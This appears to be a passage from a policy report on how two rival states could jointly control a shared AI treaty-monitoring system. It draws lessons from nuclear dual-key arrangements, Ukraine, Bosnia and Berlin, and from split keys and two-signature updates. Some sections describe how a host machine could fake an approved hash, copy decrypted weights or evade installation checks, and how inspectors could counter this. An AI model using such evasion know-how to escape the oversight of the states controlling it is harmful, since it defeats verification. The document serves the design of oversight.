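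The four officers in two launch centres carry out a single decision by the President. They check whether the order is genuine but are not asked whether it is wise. Wiese explains that the reliability programme screens out people who might launch without an order and also people who would be less likely to turn their keys when they receive one. The second test would make no sense for a console shared by A and B, because B's officer would be there to refuse when B's government objected. Both officers in a Minuteman launch centre serve the same government, so their two keys protect it against a disloyal or mistaken individual but offer no model for what to do when two governments disagree.

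### How one centre can block another

The rules for blocking a launch are more useful to A and B, because they treat stopping and starting differently. At least two launch centres in a squadron must be able to monitor each missile and inhibit its launch. If only one can, crews must either make the missile safe or switch to special procedures, which normally include removing the launch codes from that centre. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must begin to inhibit it immediately. The U.S. Air Force requires a timer of at least 30 minutes for a launch command from a single centre, so that other centres have time to recognise and block it.

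One centre can therefore try to block a launch that needs votes from two, but it cannot delay the President's order indefinitely, because several centres acting together can override it. Wiese presents this override as protection against a rogue crew that tries to stop an authorised launch.

A and B could copy the squadron's lower threshold for stopping, but not its override. The squadron has more than two centres, so the others can outvote one of them, and all of them recognise an authority whose order shows which centre is in the wrong. When B blocks A, no other party can outvote B and no common superior can declare the block improper. The two states would have to replace the override with, for example, a time limit or a third party.

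The missile force also has a procedure for when crews do not respond. The War Zone's 2020 article *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* examined a report that crews must send their missiles what amounts to a stand-down order every six hours. If nobody responds to the prompt within ten minutes, the missiles begin checking for a launch command from a control aircraft, but they still need a valid command to launch. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian, adds that any other launch centre can answer the prompt.

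In this system, silence changes who may give the next order but does not trigger any order. A and B could use a similar arrangement when one capital fails to answer an urgent question about the shared AI system. The question would pass to a second office in the same government, and then perhaps to a third, before any default took effect. This would help if a duty officer was ill or a cable was broken, but not if a government had told all its offices not to answer.

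### Promises between Washington and London

Governments agreed to share control over nuclear weapons before any existed. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use atomic bombs without the other's consent. The National Security Archive (2005), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, describes this understanding as short-lived, because the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prevented any sharing of responsibility for the decision to use the bomb. Britain formally gave up the consent clause in January 1948.

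The clause was worded about as strongly as possible, covering every use against anyone with no exception for emergencies. But the United States built and held all the bombs, so Britain's consent mattered only while the Americans chose to ask for it. A's legislature could undo joint consent over an AI system in the same way, by passing a law that forbids its officials to share the decision. But if the system could not run an update without a code from B, A would still need that code after passing the law.

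Later British governments tried to recover some of what they had lost. In December 1950, after President Truman told reporters that the use of nuclear weapons in Korea was under consideration, Prime Minister Attlee flew to Washington. Truman assured him that he would consult the British before using the bomb unless the United States itself was attacked. He refused to put this in writing, saying that writing down a man's word would not improve it. In the public statement, he promised only to keep Britain "informed".

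The American bombers at British bases gave Britain a stronger claim to a say. A communiqué drafted for talks between Truman and Churchill in January 1952 made the use of those bases in an emergency a matter for "joint decision", qualified by the phrase "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". In 1953 Eisenhower reaffirmed this formula for the bases but refused to renew Truman's personal promise to Attlee. He and his secretary of state worried that other allies would hear of a wider promise and seek a veto too.

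The Murphy–Dean agreement of 1958, named after the two officials who negotiated it, set out procedures for two situations. With enough warning, the President and the Prime Minister would decide together, by conference call if possible. If radar showed an imminent attack, commanders could send their bombers towards the target at once, but the aircraft could not pass a specified line without definite instructions. The agreement thus let commanders take a reversible step, but not an irreversible one, without waiting for the leaders. The United States still did not accept a British veto as binding in a sudden attack.

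Britain kept asking for more say over American weapons as the weapons changed. When it agreed to host American submarines in 1960, Prime Minister Macmillan suggested joint decisions on any missile launched within 100 miles of British territory. Eisenhower was willing to promise to seek consent only for launches inside British territorial waters. For launches elsewhere, he would take "every possible step" to consult Britain in an emergency. The British also wanted freedom of action, and in 1961 they made sure that the joint decision did not cover British bombers carrying British weapons.

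These promises also depended on who was in office. According to the National Security Archive, the British routinely asked for them again when either country changed leaders. Kennedy confirmed them in February 1961, and Johnson did so in February 1964 and again that December with a new prime minister. Close allies could manage this with an exchange of letters. But a shared AI system might operate through several changes of government in both A and B, and a newly elected leader who had campaigned against the treaty could refuse to renew the promises.

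### A key for each government

The Thor missiles that the United States stationed in Britain gave each government a physical way to prevent a nuclear strike with them. Under an agreement of February 1958, a British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The missile could not launch without Britain's consent, and Britain acting alone could at most launch a missile whose nuclear warhead would not explode. The arrangement lasted until the two governments retired the missiles in 1963.

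The Thor keys were held by officers of two nationalities and controlled different parts of the weapon, whereas the two Minuteman keys do the same job and must turn together. Each government controlled something the other needed, and neither had to judge whether an order from the other's capital was lawful. The arrangement also gave them equal power to prevent a nuclear strike with Thor, although the United States was far stronger and owned the warheads. But the dual key covered only that missile, and Britain had no equivalent key for the American bombers on its airfields.

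American control of weapons on allied aircraft had often depended on guards, whom allied troops might have overpowered. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. An ally who seized a locked bomb would be unable to use it. This moves the power to refuse from the person beside the weapon to whoever holds the code, who may be thousands of miles away.

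Unlike a dual key, a permissive action link restrains only the ally. The United States keeps the codes, so the ally cannot use the weapon without American consent. The lock would protect both states only if each held part of the code.

A coded lock also depends on someone keeping the code secret. Blair (2015), a nuclear security scholar at Princeton and former launch officer, says that until 1977 Minuteman crews had to set a panel to eight zeroes to unlock their missiles, and that they all knew the code. The Air Force has told Congress that nobody ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. If Blair is right, for years the lock did not restrain the crews it was supposed to control. A state that shares an AI system with a rival should therefore choose its own codes and be able to change them.

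### Whether NATO allies have a veto

The United States still keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. In her 2025 study *A Nuclear Veto?*, Majnemer asks whether the allies could prevent Washington from using them. Only the United States has what she calls positive control, the ability to authorise use. Negative control is the ability to prevent use after the United States has authorised it.

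Formally, the allies have a great deal of negative control. NATO's stated policy in 2022 was that a nuclear mission needs approval from the American president, the British prime minister and NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, to which every member except France belongs. But Majnemer finds that allies without nuclear bombs on their soil could do little if the United States went ahead without the group's approval. Some of them have agreed to support a nuclear mission with refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences. If they withheld that support, the United States could use its own aircraft instead.

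Host countries have more power, especially if their own pilots are supposed to deliver the bombs. In Italy, 10 to 15 bombs at Ghedi air base are for Italian aircraft, so the Italian government could order its pilots not to fly. Another 20 to 30 bombs at Aviano are for American aircraft with American crews. To stop those flights, Italy would have to close its airspace or obstruct American forces, a far more drastic step for an ally. Even at Ghedi, the United States could withhold the bombs and try to fly them out.

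Italy also had the strongest written promise that Majnemer quotes. Its 1962 agreement with the United States required both governments to agree to any use of the weapons stored there. But only the Jupiter missiles, which were in Italy from 1960 to 1963, had a physical dual key.

| Arrangement | Agreement on paper | What the ally could physically prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | No use without mutual consent | Nothing, since the US held the bombs |
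| American bombers in Britain, from 1952 | Joint decision, if circumstances allowed | Only what it could obstruct at its own bases |
| Thor in Britain, 1958–63 | Joint control | The launch |
| Jupiter in Italy, 1960–63 | Joint decision, under the 1962 agreement | The launch |
| Bombs for Italian aircraft at Ghedi | NATO consensus | Delivery by Italian aircraft |
| Bombs for American aircraft at Aviano | NATO consensus | Only what it could obstruct on its territory |

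The strength of the promise in the middle column is almost unrelated to what appears in the right-hand column. A and B should fill in a similar table for their own system before signing anything. If the right-hand column is empty beside A's written right to block an update, A has only B's promise to consult it.

Majnemer mainly argues that effective vetoes weaken deterrence. The bombs are supposed to deter Russia by making a nuclear response believable, and every government that can refuse makes it less believable. If Washington can act alone, the threat is more credible, but a host may become a target because of a strike it opposed. Allies near the Russian border tend to care more about credibility, while hosts further west may worry more about being dragged into a nuclear war. Many of the agreements are still secret, so she can't establish exactly what each host has obtained, but the dilemma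 does not depend on their details.

Canada's experience shows that joint authorisation has the greatest drawbacks when time is short. In 1963 Lester Pearson, then leader of the opposition, told Canadians that an American finger would be on the trigger and a Canadian one on the safety catch. The Canadian military objected that joint authorisation suited offensive weapons better than air defence, where the enemy would already be overhead. Pearson secured an agreement as prime minister, but it required consultation only "where practical", and a further document in 1965 listed emergencies in which the joint air defence commander could act without Canadian approval.

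For most of the Cold War, NATO managed with a vague nuclear procedure, which let Washington believe it was free to act and its allies believe it would ask them first. A shared AI system needs a definite rule for when A says yes and B says no. If A and B did not agree on one in advance, the people who program the system would have to choose it.

Majnemer concludes that the allies' assurance depends heavily on trust in the United States, which she argues President Trump has weakened by threatening allies. If allies with shared enemies and decades of cooperation have this difficulty, two rivals could not reasonably treat a promise to consult as a veto.

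### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A dual key suits an act that happens rarely and at a definite moment, but a shared AI system acts all the time. Suppose the monitor reads each of 100,000 chips once a minute, or 144 million readings a day. If an officer from each state spent one second approving each reading, each state would need 5,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. The officers could not notice anything wrong in one second, so their approvals would be worthless.

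Requiring both states to approve only the important outputs would be worse. The monitor's most important output is a report that one of them has broken the treaty, and that state would refuse to release it. Joint consent works for a nuclear strike because either ally may have good reason to prevent it. A state accused of cheating should have a chance to reply, but it should not be able to keep the accusation from its rival. The monitor must therefore send its reports to both capitals without needing approval from either.

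Withholding a key also has different consequences for a treaty monitor than for a nuclear weapon. In peacetime, a nuclear weapon's owners want it to stay unused, so Britain could have withheld its Thor key for five years without anything going wrong. A treaty monitor fails at its task whenever it is off, and the failure grows with every hour in which someone could be training a forbidden model. If the monitor ran only while both states held their keys in place, either state could shut it off by removing its key.

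This contrast is not absolute, because a deterrent must also work when its owners want it. Wiese says the missile force has two aims, to launch whenever the President orders it and never to launch otherwise. A veto that blocked an authorised launch in a war would be a failure too. But the President may never order a launch, whereas A and B need their monitor every day.

The shared AI may also be more like the launch centre than the missile, since it would monitor data centres as the launch centre monitors missiles. When no centre can see a missile's status, the U.S. Air Force generally requires someone to lock the missile in its safe position by hand, even without evidence that something is wrong with it. By this comparison, A and B should switch off the chips whenever the AI can't monitor them, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have them do after inadequate verification.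 The Air Force's rule is practical because it owns both the centre and the missile and loses little by locking a missile in peacetime, whereas idle data centres would be very expensive.

### Installing an update with two keys

The nuclear analogy still fits some of the things A and B must do. Installing an update is a discrete act at a known time and place, and if either state refuses, the approved version keeps running, which is usually tolerable. The analogy also fits switching off the simple meters, because a refusal leaves them on. It fits restarting the AI model less well, because the model stays off until both states turn their keys.

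Updates could use Thor's division of labour, with one state's engineers loading the new version onto the machines and the other state holding the code that activates it. The Murphy–Dean procedure for bombers suggests a way to save time. Because loading and testing can be reversed, they could go ahead while the second government was still deciding, provided that the machines could not run the new version without that government's code. This would help with an urgent repair, but not if the second government never sent the code.

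The missile rules also include checks on an installation. Before maintenance crews fit the section that carries the warhead, they load an operational code into the missile's decoder and obtain a verification number, which must match the number a separate Air Force computer has calculated. A person who has seen the expected check number for a missile's computer memory may not enter the silo until the missile's own computer has produced the number and someone has verified it, presumably because that person could rig the computer to display the right answer.

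That problem would be worse for A and B because both governments know the hash of the version they approved, and a machine running a corrupted model could simply display that hash. B's inspectors could make this harder by giving the machine a random number on the spot and asking for a hash of the number and the installed files together, which the machine could not have prepared in advance. The machine might still keep a copy of the approved version for inspections while running another, so the inspectors would also need to know what was actually running.

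Before certain launch tests, the U.S. Air Force requires a "last-look" inspection by a two-person team that did not help set up the equipment. If anyone then enters the launch tube, the team must repeat the inspection. A and B could send a fresh pair of engineers, one from each state, to check every installation before activation, and repeat the check after any later access to the machine.

Two keys would control activation but little that happens afterwards. An article in the online defence and foreign policy publication War on the Rocks similarly criticises American nuclear controls for concentrating on preventing unauthorised use before the President first authorises a strike. After a limited strike, crews might still have the codes and keys, raising the risk of an unauthorised launch just when leaders were trying to contain the war. An AI model keeps acting for months after activation,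 on records that neither state saw when it approved the model. The states would still need audits after installation and a right to stop the model if its behaviour changed.

Where the keys are kept matters more between rivals than it did between allies. Britain had no reason to expect American troops to seize its officer's Thor key, and the American officer did not have to hold a British base by force. If B's engineer kept a key in a building in A, A's police could take it. A better arrangement, based on the permissive action link, would be for B's government to keep the codes at home and send a new one for each approved installation. A could still replace the locked machine with one of its own, but B would then have no reason to believe the replacement's reports.

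## Joint control between governments with opposed aims: Ukraine, Bosnia and Berlin

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, some of its long-range nuclear weapons were in three countries other than Russia, but their launch codes were in Moscow. Russia was in much the same position as B would be if it kept the codes at home. The four governments agreed to share the decision to use the weapons. The UN and NATO later shared the decision to bomb in Bosnia, and the four powers that defeated Germany in 1945 had earlier tried to govern it together. In each case the partners wanted different things from what they jointly controlled, so they were more like A and B than Washington and London were.

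### The Soviet arsenal without a Soviet Union

The Soviet Union left behind an estimated 27,000 deployed nuclear weapons, according to Bunn and Rhinelander's *The Arms Control Obligations of the Former Soviet Union*. About 11,000 were strategic, meaning they could reach distant targets such as the United States. All the strategic forces were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

The new states negotiated the rules for these weapons in just over three weeks. On 8 December 1991, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus founded a loose association, the Commonwealth of Independent States. In its founding text, the *Agreement on the Creation of a Commonwealth of Independent States* (1991, "The World and Japan" Database), they promised single control of nuclear weapons but left the procedure to a special agreement. Interfax's *30 years ago* (2021) recounts that the four states with weapons met at Alma-Ata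 in Kazakhstan on 21 December and agreed that, until the weapons had left Belarus and Ukraine, Russia's president would decide on their use in agreement with the other leaders. But Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, told reporters that a separate agreement would settle the question of his country's strategic weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Won't Launch 1st Strike, 4 States Pledge*. The Commonwealth's members then signed an agreement on strategic forces in Minsk on 30 December.

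The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, a commentary on a later treaty, quotes the Minsk agreement on the need for "joint command of strategic forces". It also describes Russia as obliged to seek another state's agreement before using the weapons. This is weaker than an obligation to obtain agreement, because Russia could argue that it had met its duty by asking, even if Ukraine refused. Whatever the wording, Ukraine had no means of stopping a missile launched from Russia.

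According to the commentary, this right to be asked did not make Ukraine a nuclear power. In May 1992 the four states took over the Soviet Union's obligations under START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, which they could not do if they controlled any. The negotiators held that a say over Russia's use of the weapons did not amount to "control" of them. If the treaty between A and B limits the large AI models that each may have, it must likewise specify whether a model that neither can run alone counts against A's limit, B's or neither.

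Ukraine's physical position was much stronger than its legal one, because the weapons were on its territory and it could decide who went near them. It was still far from able to launch them. Time reported that Ukraine had stopped letting Russian engineers do routine maintenance on 130 SS-19 missiles, with six warheads each, and 46 SS-24s, with ten each, for a total of 1,240 warheads. Senior Russian officers also told the magazine that Ukraine was trying to break the launch codes, especially for its roughly 500 cruise missiles and bombs for aircraft, and would need six months to a year. These officers had reason to present Ukraine as a danger, so their claim is weak evidence of what Kyiv intended. It does suggest that they thought the codes would only delay a determined government that held the weapons.

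Russia could therefore stop Ukraine from firing the weapons, but could not maintain them while Ukraine held them. The Russians worried that the missiles were deteriorating. The governments were arguing about ownership, maintenance and removal, not about launching the missiles, so a clause on who may order a launch was little help. A and B could have the same argument if machines in A needed B's engineers. They should agree in advance how long B can go without access before it may treat the system's reports from A as worthless.

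Kyiv's best bargaining position came from a different consent rule, under which START could not take effect until all five parties, including the United States, had ratified it. In a letter accompanying the 1992 protocol, Ukraine's president had promised to eliminate all nuclear weapons on its territory within seven years of START's entry into force. By delaying ratification, Ukraine postponed this obligation and held up cuts that Washington and Moscow both wanted. The 1992 letters had come with no new American security assurances. Ukraine later obtained assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, and agreed in 1994 to give up the weapons. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and START took effect in December 1994, as *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991)* records. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996, which replaced shared control with Russian control.

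### Two keys for air power in Bosnia

In 1993, during the war in Bosnia, the UN Security Council declared six places "safe areas", among them Sarajevo and the eastern town of Srebrenica. Bosnian Serb forces were besieging or threatening them. The UN peacekeepers there were few and lightly armed, so the promise of safety depended on NATO aircraft. The United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), a report by Secretary-General Kofi Annan, describes in detail how the UN and NATO shared the decision to use those aircraft.

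NATO's governing council approved the arrangement on 9 August 1993. The UN Secretary-General had to authorise the first use of air power. After that, air strikes needed a "dual key", meaning that the UN Force Commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe both had to agree, each with authority from his own side.

The UN and NATO disagreed about the purpose of air power and faced different risks, although they were not rivals and many governments belonged to both. NATO wanted to make the Serbs lift the siege of Sarajevo. The UN's officials wanted to keep humanitarian aid moving and feared for their peacekeepers, whom the Serbs could capture. NATO's pilots flew out of reach of most of that danger.

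The first UN request for air support, in March 1994, failed because approval took too long. In April aircraft twice bombed Serb forces attacking Gorazde, another safe area. The Serbs then took about 150 UN personnel hostage, which gave the UN a reason to withhold approval for further strikes. Two days later the Serbs shot down a NATO aircraft, after the UN had asked its pilot to make several passes to confirm that a tank was attacking. In response, NATO's commander refused to approve any more attacks on small battlefield targets.

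In May 1995 NATO bombed ammunition bunkers near Sarajevo on two successive days. By the second afternoon the Serbs were holding or had trapped more than 400 UN personnel, and they chained some to likely targets. Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's Special Representative, instructed the UN commander in Bosnia, General Rupert Smith, that the safety of UN personnel now came before the mission's mandate. Smith argued for firmer action to break the cycle of air strikes and hostage-taking. Documents published by the National Security Archive include his example of Serbs taking hostages to prevent air strikes. The Serbs had no formal say over the strikes, but they could deter the UN from approving them. If B's engineers lived in A, A's police could put the same pressure on B, so the people who approve a stop should not be people the other state can arrest.

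### Srebrenica, 6–11 July 1995

Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica's observation posts on 6 July. The Dutch battalion there had to send its requests for air support through UN headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb before they reached Akashi. Officers in Sarajevo turned down the requests of 6 to 8 July, and UN officials in New York appear not to have known of them.

A request for air support reached Zagreb on the evening of 10 July. General Bernard Janvier, the Force Commander, decided to wait because it was dark and he thought Dutch infantry could stop the Serb infantry better than aircraft could. The next morning the Dutch soldiers sat in their bunkers expecting massive air strikes, while their superiors waited to hear that the Serb attack had resumed. One request may have been delayed for about half an hour because it was incomplete or on the wrong form, or because the fax lines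 were down. NATO aircraft that had been in the air since six o'clock flew back to Italy to refuel.

Akashi approved air support at 12:17. By about 14:30 Srebrenica had fallen, and at around 14:40 two aircraft dropped two bombs. Bosnian Serb forces threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners and shell the civilians, the Dutch defence minister asked for the attacks to stop, and Akashi agreed. Over the following days Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys. In November 1999 more than 7,300 people from Srebrenica were still missing.

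The United Nations report counts at least three refused requests, and possibly five, before the town fell. It records no refusal by NATO's commander that week. All the known refusals came from the UN's side, where a series of officials shared what looked like one key and each could refuse a request. Suppose four UN officials must approve a request in turn, and each approves 90% of the sound requests that reach them. Only about 66% of sound requests will then reach NATO for its decision. If each official takes 30 minutes, UN approval takes two hours. A treaty that gives A and B one key each should therefore limit how many officials must approve the use of each key and how long they have to answer.

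It is harder to say how much the dual key itself was to blame. Decision-makers who met in 2015 agreed that the "cumbersome" system had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015). David Harland, who worked on the UN report, thought that the failure to use air power contributed very largely to the fall of the town, and blamed the UN's command structure. But Janvier told Harland that he did not consider air power effective in that terrain, RFE/RL reported. Janvier might have made the same decision on 10 July if he had held the only key. NATO might have struck earlier if it had had sole control, though its members also had soldiers on the ground to worry about.

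Annan, who ran UN peacekeeping at the time, included himself among the officials who had been deeply reluctant to use air power. They feared reprisals, losing their humanitarian role and appearing to join the war. They also feared that once they had turned the key, they might be unable to turn it back. He concluded that they had nevertheless been wrong to declare so often, and in public, that they would use air power only as a last resort.

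### The same keys in August

Ministers from 15 countries met in London on 21 July and warned the Serbs that an attack on Gorazde would bring a decisive response. NATO then prepared for much heavier strikes and extended the threat to the other remaining safe areas. Akashi was uneasy about strikes that would follow almost automatically. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali overruled him and delegated the UN's authority to Janvier, so a civilian no longer had to approve each use of air power.

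On 28 August a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. Janvier was away on personal business, so Smith held his key. Smith first waited for a UN unit to leave Serb-held territory, where it could have become the next group of hostages. He also hid his intentions from the Serb commander, Ratko Mladić. At about eight that evening he turned the key without consulting his superiors or the governments whose troops he commanded. UN headquarters learned of it six hours later. NATO's bombing campaign, Operation Deliberate Force, began early on 30 August.

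As in July, the rule required two commanders to agree. But the UN had moved its key from a diplomat to a general, and by chance the key then passed to another general who wanted to use it. The decision was also faster because he no longer needed approval from above. A government that shares an AI system could similarly name a duty officer who may order an emergency stop without asking a minister. Letting one officer order an update that way would be much riskier.

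Later events bore out one of the fears Annan described. The strikes were supposed to continue until both commanders judged that the threat to Sarajevo had ended. But Akashi wrote to the Serb leader Radovan Karadžić that UN officials were "not in a position to stop those operations", and Janvier offered only to recommend a halt if the Serbs met his conditions. The UN and NATO did agree to pause the bombing for talks, and it resumed on 5 September. Still, two parties with equal power to start an operation may have unequal power to end it. If A and B activate an update jointly but A's technicians run the machines, B will need its own means of stopping the new version.

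### Four powers in Berlin

After the Second World War the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each governed one zone of Germany. Their commanders met in the Allied Control Council to decide matters that affected the whole country. Since the Council could act only if all four agreed, each power could block a common policy and then do as it pleased in its own zone.

On 20 March 1948 Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, the Soviet representative, walked out of a meeting of the Allied Control Council and never attended another. This effectively closed the Council, although nobody formally dissolved it, according to Academic.ru's *Allied Control Council*. President Truman later wrote that for most of Germany the walkout only formalised what had been obvious for some time, that "the four-power control machinery had become unworkable". But Berlin lay 100 miles inside the Soviet zone, and five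 days after the walkout the Soviets ordered restrictions on Western traffic to the city, according to OLLI at George Mason University's *Three Berlin Crises*. In June they blockaded it. The Western powers supplied their sectors by air and went ahead with a separate West German state.

Yet two four-power bodies kept working. One was the Berlin Air Safety Centre, which regulated flights over the city and along the air corridors to it. According to Military Wiki's *Berlin Air Safety Center*, all four powers kept air force officers in its shared office around the clock, even during the blockade, until the end of 1990.

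The Centre had an easier job than the Council. None of the four powers wanted aircraft to collide, and they had already agreed the rules for the corridors, so the officers did not need a new political decision each day. In February 1948 the Soviet controller proposed that civil aircraft should obtain Soviet permission in advance, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. That would have replaced the standing rules with a Soviet veto over each flight. The Western side also benefited because aircraft were harder to stop than trains, which Soviet soldiers could block by closing a barrier. To stop an aircraft, they would have had to force it down or shoot at it, and risk a war.

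The other institution that survived was Spandau Prison, which held men convicted at the Nuremberg trials. Rudolf Hess, once Hitler's deputy, was the only prisoner for his last two decades there. The Western governments became willing to free him on humanitarian grounds, but his release needed the agreement of all four powers and the Soviet Union refused. The four powers kept the prison running until he died in August 1987.

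The prison stood in West Berlin, so the Western powers could have opened the gate at any time. They accepted the Soviet veto anyway, presumably because their own right to be in the city rested on four-power agreements that they did not want to be the ones to break. This is an exception to the lesson of the Quebec Agreement, in which a promise meant little because one partner held all the bombs. A state that is physically able to ignore a rule may still obey it if it expects to lose something more valuable by breaking it.

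### Where the outcomes differed

The five arrangements differ most in what happened when someone refused consent.

| Arrangement | Who could act alone in practice | What happened without consent | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons in Ukraine | Russia kept the codes, and Ukraine could keep Russian engineers out | No launch, but the missiles went without maintenance | Narrow for use, much broader once ownership and removal were in dispute |
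| Air power in Bosnia | Neither could start, but NATO could largely continue | No attack, while Serb forces advanced | Narrow, with no agreement on its purpose |
| Control Council | Each power in its own zone | No common policy | Governing a country |
| Air Safety Centre | Soviet forces, by using or threatening force | Flights continued under the existing rules | Narrow and technical |
| Spandau Prison | The Western powers, had they broken the agreement | Hess stayed in prison | Narrow |

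In Bosnia, doing nothing helped whoever was attacking, so a rule that required two approvals favoured the Serbs whenever the approvers hesitated. Requiring both states to agree before stopping a shared AI system would have the same flaw, so the case supports letting either state order a stop alone.

The Air Safety Centre had the most useful default. Its normal work continued unless someone took drastic action against it, so its officers could disagree about a great deal without closing the office. A and B could run their monitor in the same way. A joint technical staff would apply rules that both governments had already approved, and only changes to those rules would go to a political council, so the monitor could keep working if the council collapsed.

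Spandau shows the risk of that design, since a default that keeps a body working also preserves decisions that most of its members no longer support. A veto over updates could similarly keep A or B on an outdated model. A review date would help only if failing to agree at the review had a consequence.

A narrow task does not guarantee success either. The decision to launch an air strike is about as narrow as a shared decision can be, but the UN and NATO disagreed about what strikes were for. The Centre's officers had both a narrow task and a common purpose. A treaty monitor would also have a narrow task, but a cheating state would not share the monitor's purpose.

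### Interest as a rival explanation

The consent rules may have made little difference, and each outcome may have followed from what the governments wanted. Ukraine's parliament had declared in July 1990, before the Minsk agreement, that the country would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. Budjeryn (2026) writes in *Atoms for Peace and Atoms for War in Ukraine's Nuclear History* that the Chornobyl disaster influenced Ukraine's decision to surrender the weapons, and that this decision ultimately exposed the country to Russian predation. On this view, Ukraine gave up the arsenal mainly because of its history and its need for foreign support, and would probably have done so whatever the terms of the clause on use.

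The evidence from Bosnia is stronger, because the formal rules changed little between July and August 1995 but the results were opposite. According to a conference transcript on YU Historija, the former British diplomat David Hannay believed that the Security Council's June 1993 resolution already gave most of the authority needed for robust action. UN officials had earlier argued that the resolution allowed force almost only in self-defence. In September 1995 they told the Security Council that it also covered defending the mission's mandate, including deterring attacks on the safe areas. Annan's report attributes the new reading to a change of political will. Results also differed under the same rule in Berlin, where the same four governments needed one another's agreement in all three bodies but only the Allied Control Council stopped working.

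The governments' interests explain much of this, but not all of it. The Western powers wanted to release Hess and had the means to do it, yet the rule kept him in prison. Ukraine got more time and attention from Washington because START could not take effect until Ukraine ratified it. On the morning of 11 July, when the Dutch battalion wanted help and NATO had aircraft in the air, the chain of approvals took hours when the town had little time left. Rules seem to matter most over short periods, before governments can change their policies, and in disputes too small to be worth breaking an agreement over. An AI system that acts every minute would create many situations in which governments could not change their policies in time.

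Three cases cannot show how often joint control works. If 63% of such arrangements succeeded, three chosen at random would still all fail about one time in twenty. These three are far from a random sample, because they are famous largely for their crises, and fewer historians would study a shared office that two hostile states had run quietly for decades.

We also can't isolate the effect of any one feature from these cases. Between July and September 1995, the UN changed who held its key and moved many of its soldiers out of the Serbs' reach, France and Britain contributed heavy guns, Croatian forces defeated the Serbs in neighbouring Croatia, and American diplomats began a new peace effort. Any of these might have made the bombing possible without the others. The Air Safety Centre likewise combined a narrow task, a safe default and a shared interest, so we can't tell from its survival which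 of the three A and B could do without.

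## Technical means of joint control: split keys, signed updates and governed chips

Ukraine could not fire the Soviet missiles on its territory because Moscow held the launch codes. Cryptography could give A and B a more even arrangement, in which neither state holds a complete code. These controls work well when an action needs something that only one state can supply, such as its signature, but much less well when everything depends on a machine in the rival's building.

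### Dividing a key between two capitals

Suppose A and B encrypt the weights of their shared system, so that nobody can run the model without a key. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the key be a whole number from 0 to 96, and let sums wrap round at 97, as hours wrap round at 12. If the key is 41, A could hold 60 and B could hold 78. These add up to 138, which wraps round to 138 − 97 = 41.

B learns nothing about the key from its own part. If A's part were 0 the key would be 78, if it were 1 the key would be 79, and so on through all 97 possibilities. A faster computer would not help B, because the number 78 is consistent with every key. (A real key has dozens of digits, so that nobody can simply try them all.)

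A would be unwise to leave its 60 with a single official, who might fall ill or take a bribe. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several people so that a chosen number of them can recover it. For a threshold of two, A takes a line that starts at 60 and rises by a random amount, here 7, at each step: 60 + 7x. Three officials receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 67, 74 and 81. Any two of them can work back to the start of the line:

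- The first and second calculate 2 × 67 − 74 = 60.
- The second and third calculate 3 × 74 − 2 × 81 = 60.
- The first and third calculate (3 × 67 − 81) ÷ 2 = 60.

One official alone can't work out where the line starts, because a line through 67 could start anywhere. B can divide its 78 however it likes. Forethought's divided weights would use the same kind of mathematics.

A key that needs both parts also lets either state deny the system to the other. If A deletes its part, 60, or two of its three officials burn their shares, B has only its own part, 78, and all 97 possible keys are equally likely. Neither state can decrypt the stored weights again. As with two physical keys, A could stop the system alone the next time the machine needed the key, but this stop would be permanent.

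The two states could guard against either one refusing to use its share of the key by adding a neutral third party and letting any two of the three recover the key. But B and the third party could then decrypt the weights without A. No way of dividing the key protects A from use without its consent and also protects B from A's refusal, so the states have to choose between these protections in the treaty.

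A could also sabotage a session by supplying 61 instead of 60. The machine would calculate 42, the decryption would fail, and B could not tell whether the machine was faulty or A had sabotaged the session. If each state had deposited a hash of its part in advance, B could find out which part was wrong.

A divided key protects the weights in storage but not in use. To run the model, some machine has to add the two shares, 60 and 78, and it then holds the key and soon afterwards the readable weights. If A controls that machine, it may be able to copy the key and the weights. A could then run the model whenever it likes, even though B agreed to only one session. Choosing a new key would not help B, because A would already have the readable weights.

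### Updates that need two signatures

Each state approves an update by signing that exact package of software with a private key it keeps at home, so nobody has to put a key together. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody, including the machine's host, can reuse the signature for a different package.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a procedure for updates that need several parties' approval. The machine calculates the update package's hash, then ignores any signature from a party not on its list and any second signature from the same party. It checks the remaining signatures against the parties' public keys and installs the package only if enough are valid. A and B would require two out of two, and ignoring duplicates prevents either state from meeting that requirement alone by signing twice.

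Phones and computers already check a manufacturer's signature in this way, and checking a second one takes almost no extra time. Many devices also have secure boot, which repeats the check whenever the device starts. Some have rollback protection, which stores the latest version number and rejects anything older. Without it, A could reinstall an outdated version that both states had once signed. Rollback protection also blocks legitimate rollbacks, but A and B could allow one by signing the old version again under a new number.

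Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change to a whole system might need more signatures than an adjustment within a set range. Their scheme also lets an update change who must approve later updates, which makes the list of signers the most sensitive part of any package. B could permanently give up its veto by signing one package without reading it properly. The designers could make the list impossible to alter, but then the states could not replace a stolen signing key.

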